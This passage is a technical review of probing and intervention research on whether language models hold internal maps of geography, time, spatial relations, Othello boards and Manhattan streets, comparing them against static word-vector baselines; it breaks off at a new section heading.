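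On places that GloVe covers, the averaged GloVe vectors predicted latitude with an $R^2$ of 0.47 and longitude with 0.53, while Llama-2-7B scored 0.88 on both. The words in places' names therefore account for about half of the variation in location. Llama's improvement comes from processing in its layers, since its input vectors, averaged over a name's tokens before any layer has changed them, scored 0.53 and 0.60, about as well as static embeddings.

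Barenholtz looked for the words that could carry such a signal. Names of places further east have GloVe vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", while names of places further west are closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". Names of southern places are closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". Similarity to a single word correlated with a place's latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

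Part of Llama's advantage might come from identifying which place a name refers to. The average of the vectors for "San" and "Jose" gives little indication of whether the place is in California or Costa Rica. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it links with. The following results are for the 5,984 places and 4,707 people in the test set that have such a vector.

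| Representation | Latitude / longitude $R^2$ | Median error | Year of death $R^2$ | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
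| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

In predicting year of death, the entity vectors had an $R^2$ statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. In predicting the locations of places, they matched Pythia's $R^2$, but their typical error was twice as large. The two measures differ because $R^2$ squares the errors, so a few towns placed on the wrong continent lower it more than hundreds placed slightly off. Pythia must place most towns fairly well and a minority very badly. Barenholtz summarizes this result as "Static vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates", which is true only for $R^2$.

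### Countries, or a map?

Barenholtz tested how much geography a high $R^2$ requires by building an oracle, an artificial predictor that receives each place's true country and always returns the average coordinates of that country's training places. The oracle has no information about where a town lies within its country, yet its $R^2$ was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama's. Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about country labels therefore applies even to the best scores.

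To measure accuracy within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true positions and correlated the remainders. A predictor given only the country scores 0 on this test. GloVe scored 0.06 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude, and Llama scored 0.35 and 0.23. Llama's predictions therefore contain some information about position within countries, but their detail was more noise than signal. Replacing every prediction with the model's average prediction for that country raised its $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The results for dates look similar. An oracle given only the century in which a person died scores 1.00, and nothing that Barenholtz tested scored better than about 0.14 at ordering people within a century.

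One of his further analyses gives a more favourable result for the language models. He removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. This probe scored 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude when ordering places within countries. When he also removed what GloVe could predict beyond the country, the scores fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The ordinary probe probably misses much of this information because its overall error depends far more on getting the country right. Llama-2-7B seems to represent the layout of places within countries moderately well, and most of this information seems to be absent from GloVe, at least in linear form.

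Barenholtz also trained the probe on four continents and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each continent. For both Llama and GloVe, the probe did worse than guessing the average position. The $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama, and −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe. With the Americas held out, Llama's median error in longitude was 152 degrees. If the model had a single coordinate system covering the globe, and the probe had found it, the predictions should have been much more accurate.

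This test is harsh, though, because a probe trained without any places in the western hemisphere has to extrapolate far beyond its training range. The probe also treats longitude as a straight line, so two islands just either side of the 180-degree meridian count as almost 360 degrees apart. Pythia's median error for Oceania was 181 degrees, although two longitudes on a globe can be at most 180 degrees apart. On held-out periods of history, the language models did slightly better than chance (0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia), but the static vectors did not (−0.11 for GloVe).

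### Pain and emotion

*The Pain Axis* (2026) reported a direction for pain in 25 open language models. Its main test set has 200 short first-person sentences. Half are about some form of pain ("The knife slices into my finger. I feel:"), and half are controls about topics such as fear, other negative emotions and neutral events ("The footsteps behind me get closer. I feel:"). Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each of these sentences and built a direction by subtracting the mean for the controls from the mean for the pain sentences. This direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on sentences not used to build it. The best keyword classifier scored 0.73, and the language models scored 0.91 to 1.00.

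The static direction also gave low scores to injuries described as painless. In the language models, the pain direction overlaps little with the fear direction (a cosine of 0.12) when the researchers subtract the average of the controls, which include the fear sentences. The overlap rises to 0.58 when they subtract neutral sentences instead. GloVe shows the same pattern, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.61, so the pattern isn't unique to language models. The static direction was poor at separating pain from intense positive experiences (an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71), while the language models separated them in every case. Averaged words apparently capture how intense an experience is better than whether it hurts.

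In a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories in which a character feels a given emotion. The prompt banned the name of the emotion and its synonyms, so that a direction built from the stories would reflect the emotion and not the word. But the ban still allowed words that usually appear near the banned ones. In one story written for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Much of that vocabulary often appears near "desperate" in ordinary text.

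The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories on 12 emotions that a different model had written from the same prompt. On new topics, averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. With these vectors, he identified the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. When he used only the static vector for each emotion's name, without the training stories, he was still right 28 to 33% of the time. On human-written Reddit comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUC by only about 0.01.

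No language model was tested on these 709 stories, so the result does not measure how far Claude exceeds the baseline. It does show that banning emotion words does not adequately control for vocabulary.

### What the baseline leaves open

Barenholtz concedes several limits. Each entity vector is already tied to a particular place or person, whereas a language model has to infer from the letters "San Jose" which city is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as do the lists of places and people. He presents them only as proof that fixed associations can suffice once somebody has identified the right entity, not as a fair competitor to a language model. The largest model he ran was Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and much larger ones may have finer maps. On the other hand, averaging words uses text so poorly that it probably understates what word associations can do.

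Static word vectors can't provide some kinds of evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues used graded scenarios, such as "The lifeguard reached him after one minute" and "The lifeguard reached him after twenty minutes". These two sentences have nearly the same average vector, so averaged vectors can't test whether a model's fear signal grows with the danger. Static vectors can't test steering either, because they have no later layers whose behaviour a researcher could change.

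For the same reason, the comparison can't show that language models lack world models, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does. The circle of months in a word embedding matches the calendar, but the embedding is only a table of numbers and predicts nothing until another program uses it. A language model could learn the same circle from the same counts and then calculate with it. Showing that simple statistics would have produced the circle explains where it came from, but not what the model does with it.

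The circle of months reflects the world even though it comes from word statistics. The months kept their order after Karkada and colleagues deleted their co-occurrences with one another, because skiing happens in winter and people write about it then. Compressing the counts recovered the time of year, a variable that never appears in the table but affects thousands of its entries. People also learn much of their geography from words, and few would say that a student who has only read about Oslo has no idea where it is.

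By contrast, Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, argue from the success of simple embeddings that a geographical map does not strictly require spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory. On that view, Word2Vec has a crude map and Llama-2 has a better one. This is a reasonable way to use the word "map", but if even simple embeddings have one, we learn little about how a model works from finding a map in it.

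Tests would be more informative if they used cases where word co-occurrence and the facts suggest different answers. Barenholtz recommends such tests, along with reporting a static baseline for every probe. Suppose a passage describes a fictional town called Little Lisbon, a day's drive north of Oslo. Averaging the word vectors would tend to place the town between Lisbon and Oslo, whereas a model that had worked out the location from the description should place it north of Oslo.

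## Places, directions and distances

During training, a language model can learn Oslo's latitude and then recall it whenever the name comes up, but it can't do this for a cup in a new story. If the cup is to the left of a plate, and the plate is on a shelf above the sink, the model has to combine these facts to work out that the cup is above the sink. Static embeddings encode Oslo's rough location but not the cup's, because the vectors for "cup" and "sink" don't change with the cup's position. Most of the well-known evidence on how language models represent space concerns places like Oslo.

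### The map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark took their list of places around the world from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and left out any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. They also made lists of places in the United States and in New York City, and three lists with dates: historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. The table gives $R^2$ for probes on the last token of each name or headline, at a layer 60% of the way through the model.

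| | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-7B, nonlinear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

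The nonlinear probes were never much better than the linear ones and were sometimes clearly worse, presumably because they overfitted. Scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher, and Llama-2 scored far higher than Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the amount of training text explains this gap, since Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

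Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little or no difference to the scores. The model seems to retrieve a place's location when it reads the name, even when the text doesn't require it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes also worked on types of place they weren't trained on. For the largest model, leaving out a whole type of place raised the average error only from 0.113 to 0.147, on the measure where random predictions give 0.5. A probe trained without lakes would fail on them if the model had unrelated directions for the latitude of cities and the latitude of lakes.

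Holding out whole areas raised the error more, especially at small scales. For US states, the largest model's error rose from 0.121 to 0.188. For the boroughs of New York, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, so a probe trained on four boroughs was of very little use for locating places in the fifth. For time, holding out an entire century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

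To look for signs that the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found several whose activity tracks location or date across every type of name. They then set two of the location neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten points in a set of Wikipedia articles where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, seven of the ten were codes for tropical climates in the Köppen climate classification. For the other, several were the word "Europe", including one in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss on the word in that sentence rose by 1.97, so its probability fell to about a seventh of what it had been if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

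These lists show that the neurons matter for some geographical predictions. But a neuron that helps to predict "Europe" could be responding to European things without encoding coordinates. In a more direct experiment, the researchers fixed a time neuron at different values and gave the model a prompt stating that a certain song, film or book "was written in 19". The model predicted different decades depending on the value. They did not try the equivalent with a space neuron.

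### A map with bends in it

A probe for latitude can't detect other functions of location. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for any that Llama-2-7B represents and found that the model's map is curved.

Suppose, for example, that three American towns, on the west coast, inland and on the east coast, have the activations (−1, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1). The first number gives the town's position from west to east, and the second is high on the coasts and low inland. The three points form a V instead of a straight line. A linear probe for longitude would score perfectly using only the first number, and would not reveal that the second exists.

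Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, lets the data choose the target. If $x_i$ is the activation for a place and $z_i$ is its location, the method finds the function $f$ on the map that is easiest to read linearly from the activations:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda_w\|w\|^2 + \lambda_f J(f)$$

An ordinary probe fixes $f$ in advance as latitude or longitude. Here $f$ can take any shape, with a penalty $J$ on sharp bends, and it must have an average of zero and a fixed spread, since otherwise a function that is zero everywhere would win. The method then looks for the next most readable function that is uncorrelated with the ones it already has, and so on. Finally, it estimates the direction $u_k$ in which the model stores each function, which gives the shape of the whole map: $\phi(z) = u_1f_1(z) + u_2f_2(z) + \dots$

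Modell ran this on 17,381 places in the mainland United States from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, holding out half for testing. Three functions were consistently much easier to read than the rest, and the best of them scored higher than either latitude or longitude, so the model's main axes are probably not latitude and longitude. For release dates, the most readable function was almost exactly the year, and further functions added curvature to the line.

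He then rotated the top 32 space functions, which mixes them without losing information so that each is close to zero over most of the map. Many of the rotated functions picked out a single US state. This supports the suspicion that the model represents geography partly through features for whether a place belongs to a region. It also fits a conjecture by Gurnee and Tegmark that the model locates a place by combining reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities. However, the rotation favours local patches, and mixing enough smooth waves across a map can produce patches even if the model has no features for states, so only the match with actual state borders is evidence for such features.

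Word statistics alone can explain the curvature. Karkada and colleagues' slow waves across the map of US states would produce the same kind of bent sheet in a word embedding. The sheet is also smooth partly because Modell chose to penalize sharp bends.

Modell tested whether the model uses the curve for time. He took 1,400 songs, films and books, asked the model for the release year, and added the point on the curve for a target year to the activation at the last token of the title. This made years near the target more probable. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. It fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although release dates remain readable in the later layers. By then the attention heads have probably copied the date to the end of the prompt, so changing it at the title comes too late. Modell did not steer the model's map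 of places.

### Pushing a city off its location

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on the representations of places in two smaller models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, they found that nonlinear probes consistently did better than linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo. They also improved how some probes were scored by measuring distance over the surface of a sphere, so that 180 degrees east and 180 degrees west count as the same longitude.

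The main experiment gave GPT-Neo prompts of the form "Paris is located in the country of", with the city's administrative region after its name. The researchers took the activation of the name's last token at layer 12 and moved it in 80 small steps, using the probe's error $\mathcal{L}$ as a guide:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h} \quad\text{(towards the true location)}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h} \quad\text{(away from it)}$$

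Moving cities away from their true locations in GPT-Neo's internal coordinates lowered its accuracy by 0.496, to almost zero, so it must have started at about one half. Moving them towards their true locations raised accuracy by only 0.0018, which means that correcting the coordinates fixed almost none of the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates had little to add because the model was already close to its best, but it was still getting around half the countries wrong.

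The large drop is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two procedures do not move the activation equally far. For a linear probe with a squared error, each step towards the true location removes a fixed share of the remaining error, and each step away adds the same share. If the share is 5%, 80 steps towards the true location reduce an error of 200 km to 3 km, while 80 steps away increase it to about 10,000 km. An activation that far from normal could ruin many predictions, including ones unrelated to location. It would help to compare the results with moving the activation equally far in random directions, but Chen and colleagues report only the two directions above for this experiment.

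The researchers did use random noise in a related experiment, where a separate classifier had to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Noise left the classifier's accuracy unchanged, while moving the cities' activations away from their true locations lowered it. The researchers also moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, though not by enough to change its answer. This is the best evidence in the study, because the scores changed in the specific direction the hypothesis predicts. However, the researchers trained this classifier themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the words GPT-Neo produces would have changed.

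*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats the next-word experiment as an example of the right kind of test. According to the paper, the researchers made the match between the model's internal layout and the real one better or worse, and the model's answers got worse when the match did. That describes the design fairly, but improving the match brought almost no benefit, so the results fit equally well with a model that mainly recalls each city's country rather than working it out from a position.

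### Above, left and behind

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied spatial relations stated in a prompt, such as a cup being above a table and a book being to the cup's left. They recorded activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small open model from Meta, using 61 objects and six relations. If the model has something like three-dimensional space inside it, its directions for "above" and "below" should be opposite, its directions for "above" and "left" should be at right angles, and its direction for "above and to the left" should be the sum of the "above" and "left" directions.

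To extract the axes, they trained a linear probe to recognize each relation from the last token before the full stop. Each probe's weights form a direction, approximately the average activation for its relation minus the average for all the others. The probes were almost perfect, but this is weak evidence of how the model represents space, because each sentence contains the relation word, such as "above". Probes trained on averaged static word vectors could presumably do as well.

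The table shows how closely each direction matches the reverse of its partner, where 1 means the two are exact opposites and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Pair | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left / right | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| above / below | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| in front / behind | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Only the directions for "left" and "right" are close to opposite. Those for "in front" and "behind" are almost at right angles, as though unrelated. Combined relations also fit poorly, since the sum of "above" and "right" has a cosine of only 0.39 with the direction for "diagonally above and right".

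Tehenan and colleagues base their conclusion on different scores, which they computed after reducing the directions to three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few axes along which a set of vectors varies most. In the reduced space, every pair scored at least 0.98 at layer 24, and the four diagonals in the plane averaged 0.99.

Some of this improvement may come from the method. PCA usually begins by subtracting the average of all the vectors. For two vectors at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are exact opposites. Six directions don't automatically become opposite pairs this way, and the vectors could well contain three real axes plus a component that all six relations share, such as "this sentence describes a position". But to know how impressive 0.98 is, we would need to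 put six unrelated directions through the same steps.

The researchers then steered the model by adding one of the directions at the final token. They asked the model where the object was and checked whether its answer contained the matching word. It did in all 100 cases for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in only 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that can't explain the much worse result for "behind", which is one word.

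A bigger difficulty is that adding the "left" direction just before the model answers may only have made the word "left" more likely, without moving the object in the model's internal layout. A question whose answer is not a direction would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the prompt puts a book to the right of a cup and a lamp to the left of the cup, and asks which object is in the middle. If steering moved the book to the far left, past the lamp, the answer should change from "cup" to "lamp".

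One other result does go beyond the words in the prompt. When a sentence puts the first object above the second, the activations for the second object appear in roughly the mirror-image position, which correctly places it below the first, although the word "below" never occurs. Tehenan and colleagues show this only in a plot, without a score.

### Losing track over several steps

An, Yang and colleagues (2026) set harder problems in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. The answer is never stated, so the model has to work it out. The relational task links facts about pairs of objects. Each relation is a step of length one, such as (−1, 0, 0) for left and (0, 0, 1) for above. If the lamp is to the left of the chair and the book is above the lamp, the book is at (−1, 0, 1) from the chair, which is above it and to the left. In another task, the model has to work out which way somebody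 is facing after a series of turns. In the last, the model gets a list of movements, rotations, reflections and other operations, and has to find the final coordinates.

The models had to answer in a single token, without writing out any reasoning. An and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the correct position or heading from each layer. These are the results in English, with the accuracy of the model's answers followed by the $R^2$ of the best layer's probe.

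| Model | Relations | Headings | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 50.0% / 0.31 | 23.0% / 0.00 | 55.5% / 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.0% / 0.37 | 28.0% / −0.01 | 62.0% / 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.0% / 0.38 | 2.0% / −0.01 | 2.0% / 0.39 |

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, position was most readable around layers 19 and 20 and then declined sharply towards the output. The paper's text puts the peak for movements at about 0.25 near layer 16, which disagrees with its table. In the base model, by contrast, the best layer for both tasks was 31, the highest that the table lists for any model.

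Patching in activations from a problem with a different position shifted the model's answers on the movement task towards that position. The effect was strongest in the middle layers (14 to 18) and very small in the final layers.

An and colleagues conclude that models build spatial representations but integrate them weakly into their answers. The fading of these representations in the last layers doesn't by itself show weak integration. Once a model has computed that the book is above and to the left and selected the matching option, the last layers can drop the coordinates without causing any error.

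The comparison between models is better evidence. Position is as readable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct as in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but Llama answers almost nothing correctly. Its 2% accuracy is far below chance on the heading task, so Llama was probably failing to answer in the required format. Whatever the cause, the model contained some of the relevant information and did not turn it into an answer.

By contrast, Qwen seems not to have worked out headings in the first place, since it did about as well as random guessing and the probes found nothing at any layer. The probes could have missed a nonlinear representation, but the poor answers suggest there was little to find. The model's mistakes tended towards common directions such as north and east. Removing the most important spatial features found by a sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy on headings by 29%, which is odd for a task the model can't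 do. If this is a relative drop from 28%, it leaves about 20%, and the features may have had more to do with which option the model tends to choose than with geometry.

On spatial relations, Qwen often got one axis right and the other wrong, as we would expect if its internal position is only roughly correct. Many of its errors on movements were arithmetic mistakes. A single missing ability therefore does not explain all the spatial errors, and we should not expect one repair to fix them. The features that mattered for the different tasks overlapped by only 12 to 18%, which is evidence against a single internal space that serves all the tasks.

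*SpatialText* (2026), a set of purely verbal tests, found a similar divide. Models were good at retrieving stated spatial facts and at reasoning in a fixed frame such as north and south, but failed badly when they had to take the viewpoint of someone inside the scene. They tended to fall back on common associations, such as placing a bed to the north, so they seem to have used word statistics instead of computing the layout.

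All the models in An and colleagues' study had seven or eight billion parameters. Today's leading models are much larger and usually write out their reasoning before answering, so they can store each intermediate position as text. An and colleagues suspect that this makes up for the models' fragile internal representations. The study's accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

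### A city learned from distances and bearings

A model might also work out a layout during training from descriptions that never state it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) scattered 1,024 invented places over a 100 by 100 km square and wrote sentences that gave the distance and bearing from one place to another, but no coordinates. They further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on these sentences. Each place's name was a new token, so the model had no earlier associations with it.

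After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. With 40% of the pairs, the error was 2.63%. A probe (a small neural network) could read the coordinates of places from the model's last layer with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the model trained on the pairs. The distances between the places' activations also matched the distances on the map, a result that doesn't depend on a probe.

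No single sentence gives the distance for an unseen pair, so the model must have combined many statements. It is less clear whether a simpler learner could have found the same map. Avery and colleagues' static methods mostly failed when every pair of cities appeared equally often, but their statements contained no numbers. In Xia and colleagues' data, a place in the south-west corner has almost everything else to its north-east, so its name keeps occurring with a particular range of bearings. Word counts could capture this pattern. Xia and colleagues did not test a static baseline, but it seems unlikely that one would get within 1.2 km.

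The model also learned this layout over ten passes through the training data and stored it in its parameters, so the layout is more like Llama's knowledge of Oslo than like the example of the cup above the sink. The experiment shows how a language model could learn a consistent map from scattered remarks, but it doesn't show that a model can build one while reading a single page.

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recalling facts about well-documented real places from describing places the model has not seen. It points out that coordinates written as text don't show which places are close together; 9.99 and 10.01, for instance, have no digits in common. When the researchers gave a model locations as continuous quantities instead, its activations appeared more spatially organized.

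Xia and colleagues then trained their model on shortest routes through the city's roads. When asked for a route between two places that it had seen only in routes to or from other places, the model gave exactly the right route 84% of the time. A probe could also read the current position at each step of a route, with an average error of about 3 km.

The model handled detours badly. The researchers took 10,000 routes that it had got right and changed one step. When they put it on a different road, its next choice of road was correct only 12% of the time, and it finished 27 km from the destination on average. When they reversed its direction, it finished 56 km away. It recovered better at junctions where the training routes often turned. Since the probe for position used only undisturbed routes, we don't know whether the model stopped representing its position correctly or still represented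 it but couldn't find a road from there.

The training routes may be part of the reason. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on random walks with models trained on shortest paths. Only the models trained on random walks formed a representation of space that also worked well for kinds of routes not in their training data.

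## Internal maps in models trained on game moves and taxi routes

When a model gets lost, it may represent the wrong position, or it may represent the right one but fail to find a road from it. To tell which, researchers need to know the true position at every step, and to read and change the position the model represents. They can do all three with small models trained from scratch on one closed world, such as a board game or the streets of one city. A short program can compute the true state after any list of moves, so researchers know what the model should represent. The training data contain the moves but never the state, so a model that represents the state must have inferred it from the moves.

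### A board that never appears in the input

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, such as "E6", although a disc may change colour many times. Averaging static vectors for the moves could reveal which squares have discs on them but not their colours, because the colours depend on the order of play.

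Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the move lists of 20 million Othello games, all made up of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. It started with no information about the rules, or even about which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy on data with no games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

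They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random parameters. A probe with one hidden layer of neurons got only 1.7% wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry this raised, that a probe this flexible might be computing the board on its own. The random network provides some evidence against this, because its activations also contain information about the moves, yet the flexible probe still got 25% of squares wrong there. But the trained model might have computed only part of the board, and the probe the rest.

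### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues removed most of this worry by training a linear probe to read whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. It classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, while a linear probe trained to read black or white reached only 75%.

The two descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, so the difference may seem odd. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then

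$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can only compute $am + bt + k$. When $m$ and $t$ are both +1 or both −1, the colour is +1, and adding these two cases gives $2k = 2$. When they have opposite signs, the colour is −1, and adding those cases gives $2k = -2$. No choice of weights satisfies both equations, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour even if the model represents $m$ and $t$ perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can, because it can multiply $m$ by $t$.

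Coding discs as "mine" and "yours" is also more practical for the model than coding them as black and white, because the rules are the same for both players and one set of calculations can find legal moves for either. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to every other move, which separates the two players' moves. Researchers first looked for black and white discs, as people see them, and so concluded that the representation was nonlinear.

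Both groups tested whether the model uses its internal board by editing it. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in the later layers until their probe classified one disc as black instead of white. Changing a disc's color changes which moves are legal, so if the altered board has ten legal moves, the model's ten most probable moves should be exactly those. The edit reduced the average number of errors, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. Edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors), where the model couldn't have memorized the right answer. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors simply by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction, and 0.02 when they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

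These results are much stronger than any in the last section on Llama-2's map of the world. The hypothesis predicts a specific set of moves for each edited board, and the model produces almost exactly that set. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that later work on chess reached similar conclusions.

### When the model has a board but doesn't use it

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Even a version with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read around 90% of the board from the first layer of every version. Editing the internal representation of the board didn't change the one-layer models' moves as expected, but four layers were enough for the edits to work.

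In the full model, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues edited only one layer at a time, which makes failures harder to interpret. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which many layers gradually write the board and from which they also read. The model has presumably done most of its reading by the last two layers, which would explain why the board can still be decoded there but editing it has no effect.

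The model also has other ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

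Some of the rules are visible in individual neurons. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board using a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about squares. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. A typical neuron responds when a certain move is legal along a certain diagonal. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one such pattern, they reported an effect 5 to 10 times stronger on moves that depend on that pattern than on other moves. However, that ratio counts only cases where the move's probability fell almost to zero, which happened at most about a quarter of the time. The average fall in probability was only twice as large, at 0.062 for moves that depend on the pattern and 0.031 for the rest. These neurons therefore help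 the model find legal moves, but much of that computation happens elsewhere in the network.

### Directions through Manhattan

A model's legal moves are weaker evidence of an internal map than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no representation of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

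The researchers built their main test from records of taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example contains an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and a token that marks the end. The researchers made three sets of routes between the origins and destinations: shortest paths, shortest paths with noise to imitate traffic, and random walks. They trained models from scratch on each set. In all three cases, nearly 100% of the next turns the models predicted were legal, and at least 96% of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid.

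Vafa and colleagues therefore looked for differences that single turns don't show. In their compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after the first route, and the pair failed if the model gave any move in them a probability of 1% or less after the second. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different places, so the model should allow different continuations.

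The random-walk model distinguished different places almost perfectly but passed the compression test only half the time. The shortest-path model passed it 10% of the time. The compression test is very strict. If continuations average 80 moves, a set of 30 gives the model 2,400 chances to fail, so an independent failure rate of about one move in 3,500 would make it fail on half of all pairs.

The researchers also reconstructed the map that each model's routes imply. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and follows 6,400 of the model's routes. Whenever a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds a false street, choosing the one that best fits the moves that follow. The random-walk model's map was a tangle, with some streets running in physically impossible directions and others that would have to pass over the real ones. When the researchers added random errors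 to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much cleaner. They concluded that the model's false streets did not come from occasional mistakes in following a correct map.

This control rules out only isolated, random slips. Somebody with a perfect map who misjudges their position by two blocks would give a series of directions that are all correct for the wrong place, and the reconstruction would turn these into false streets too.

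The models did worse when forced to take detours. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the random-walk model's moves, each with the legal move the model ranked lowest, it completed a valid route only 51% of the time. Replacing just one move in ten cut the shortest-path model's success rate to 6%.

### The map inside the taxi model

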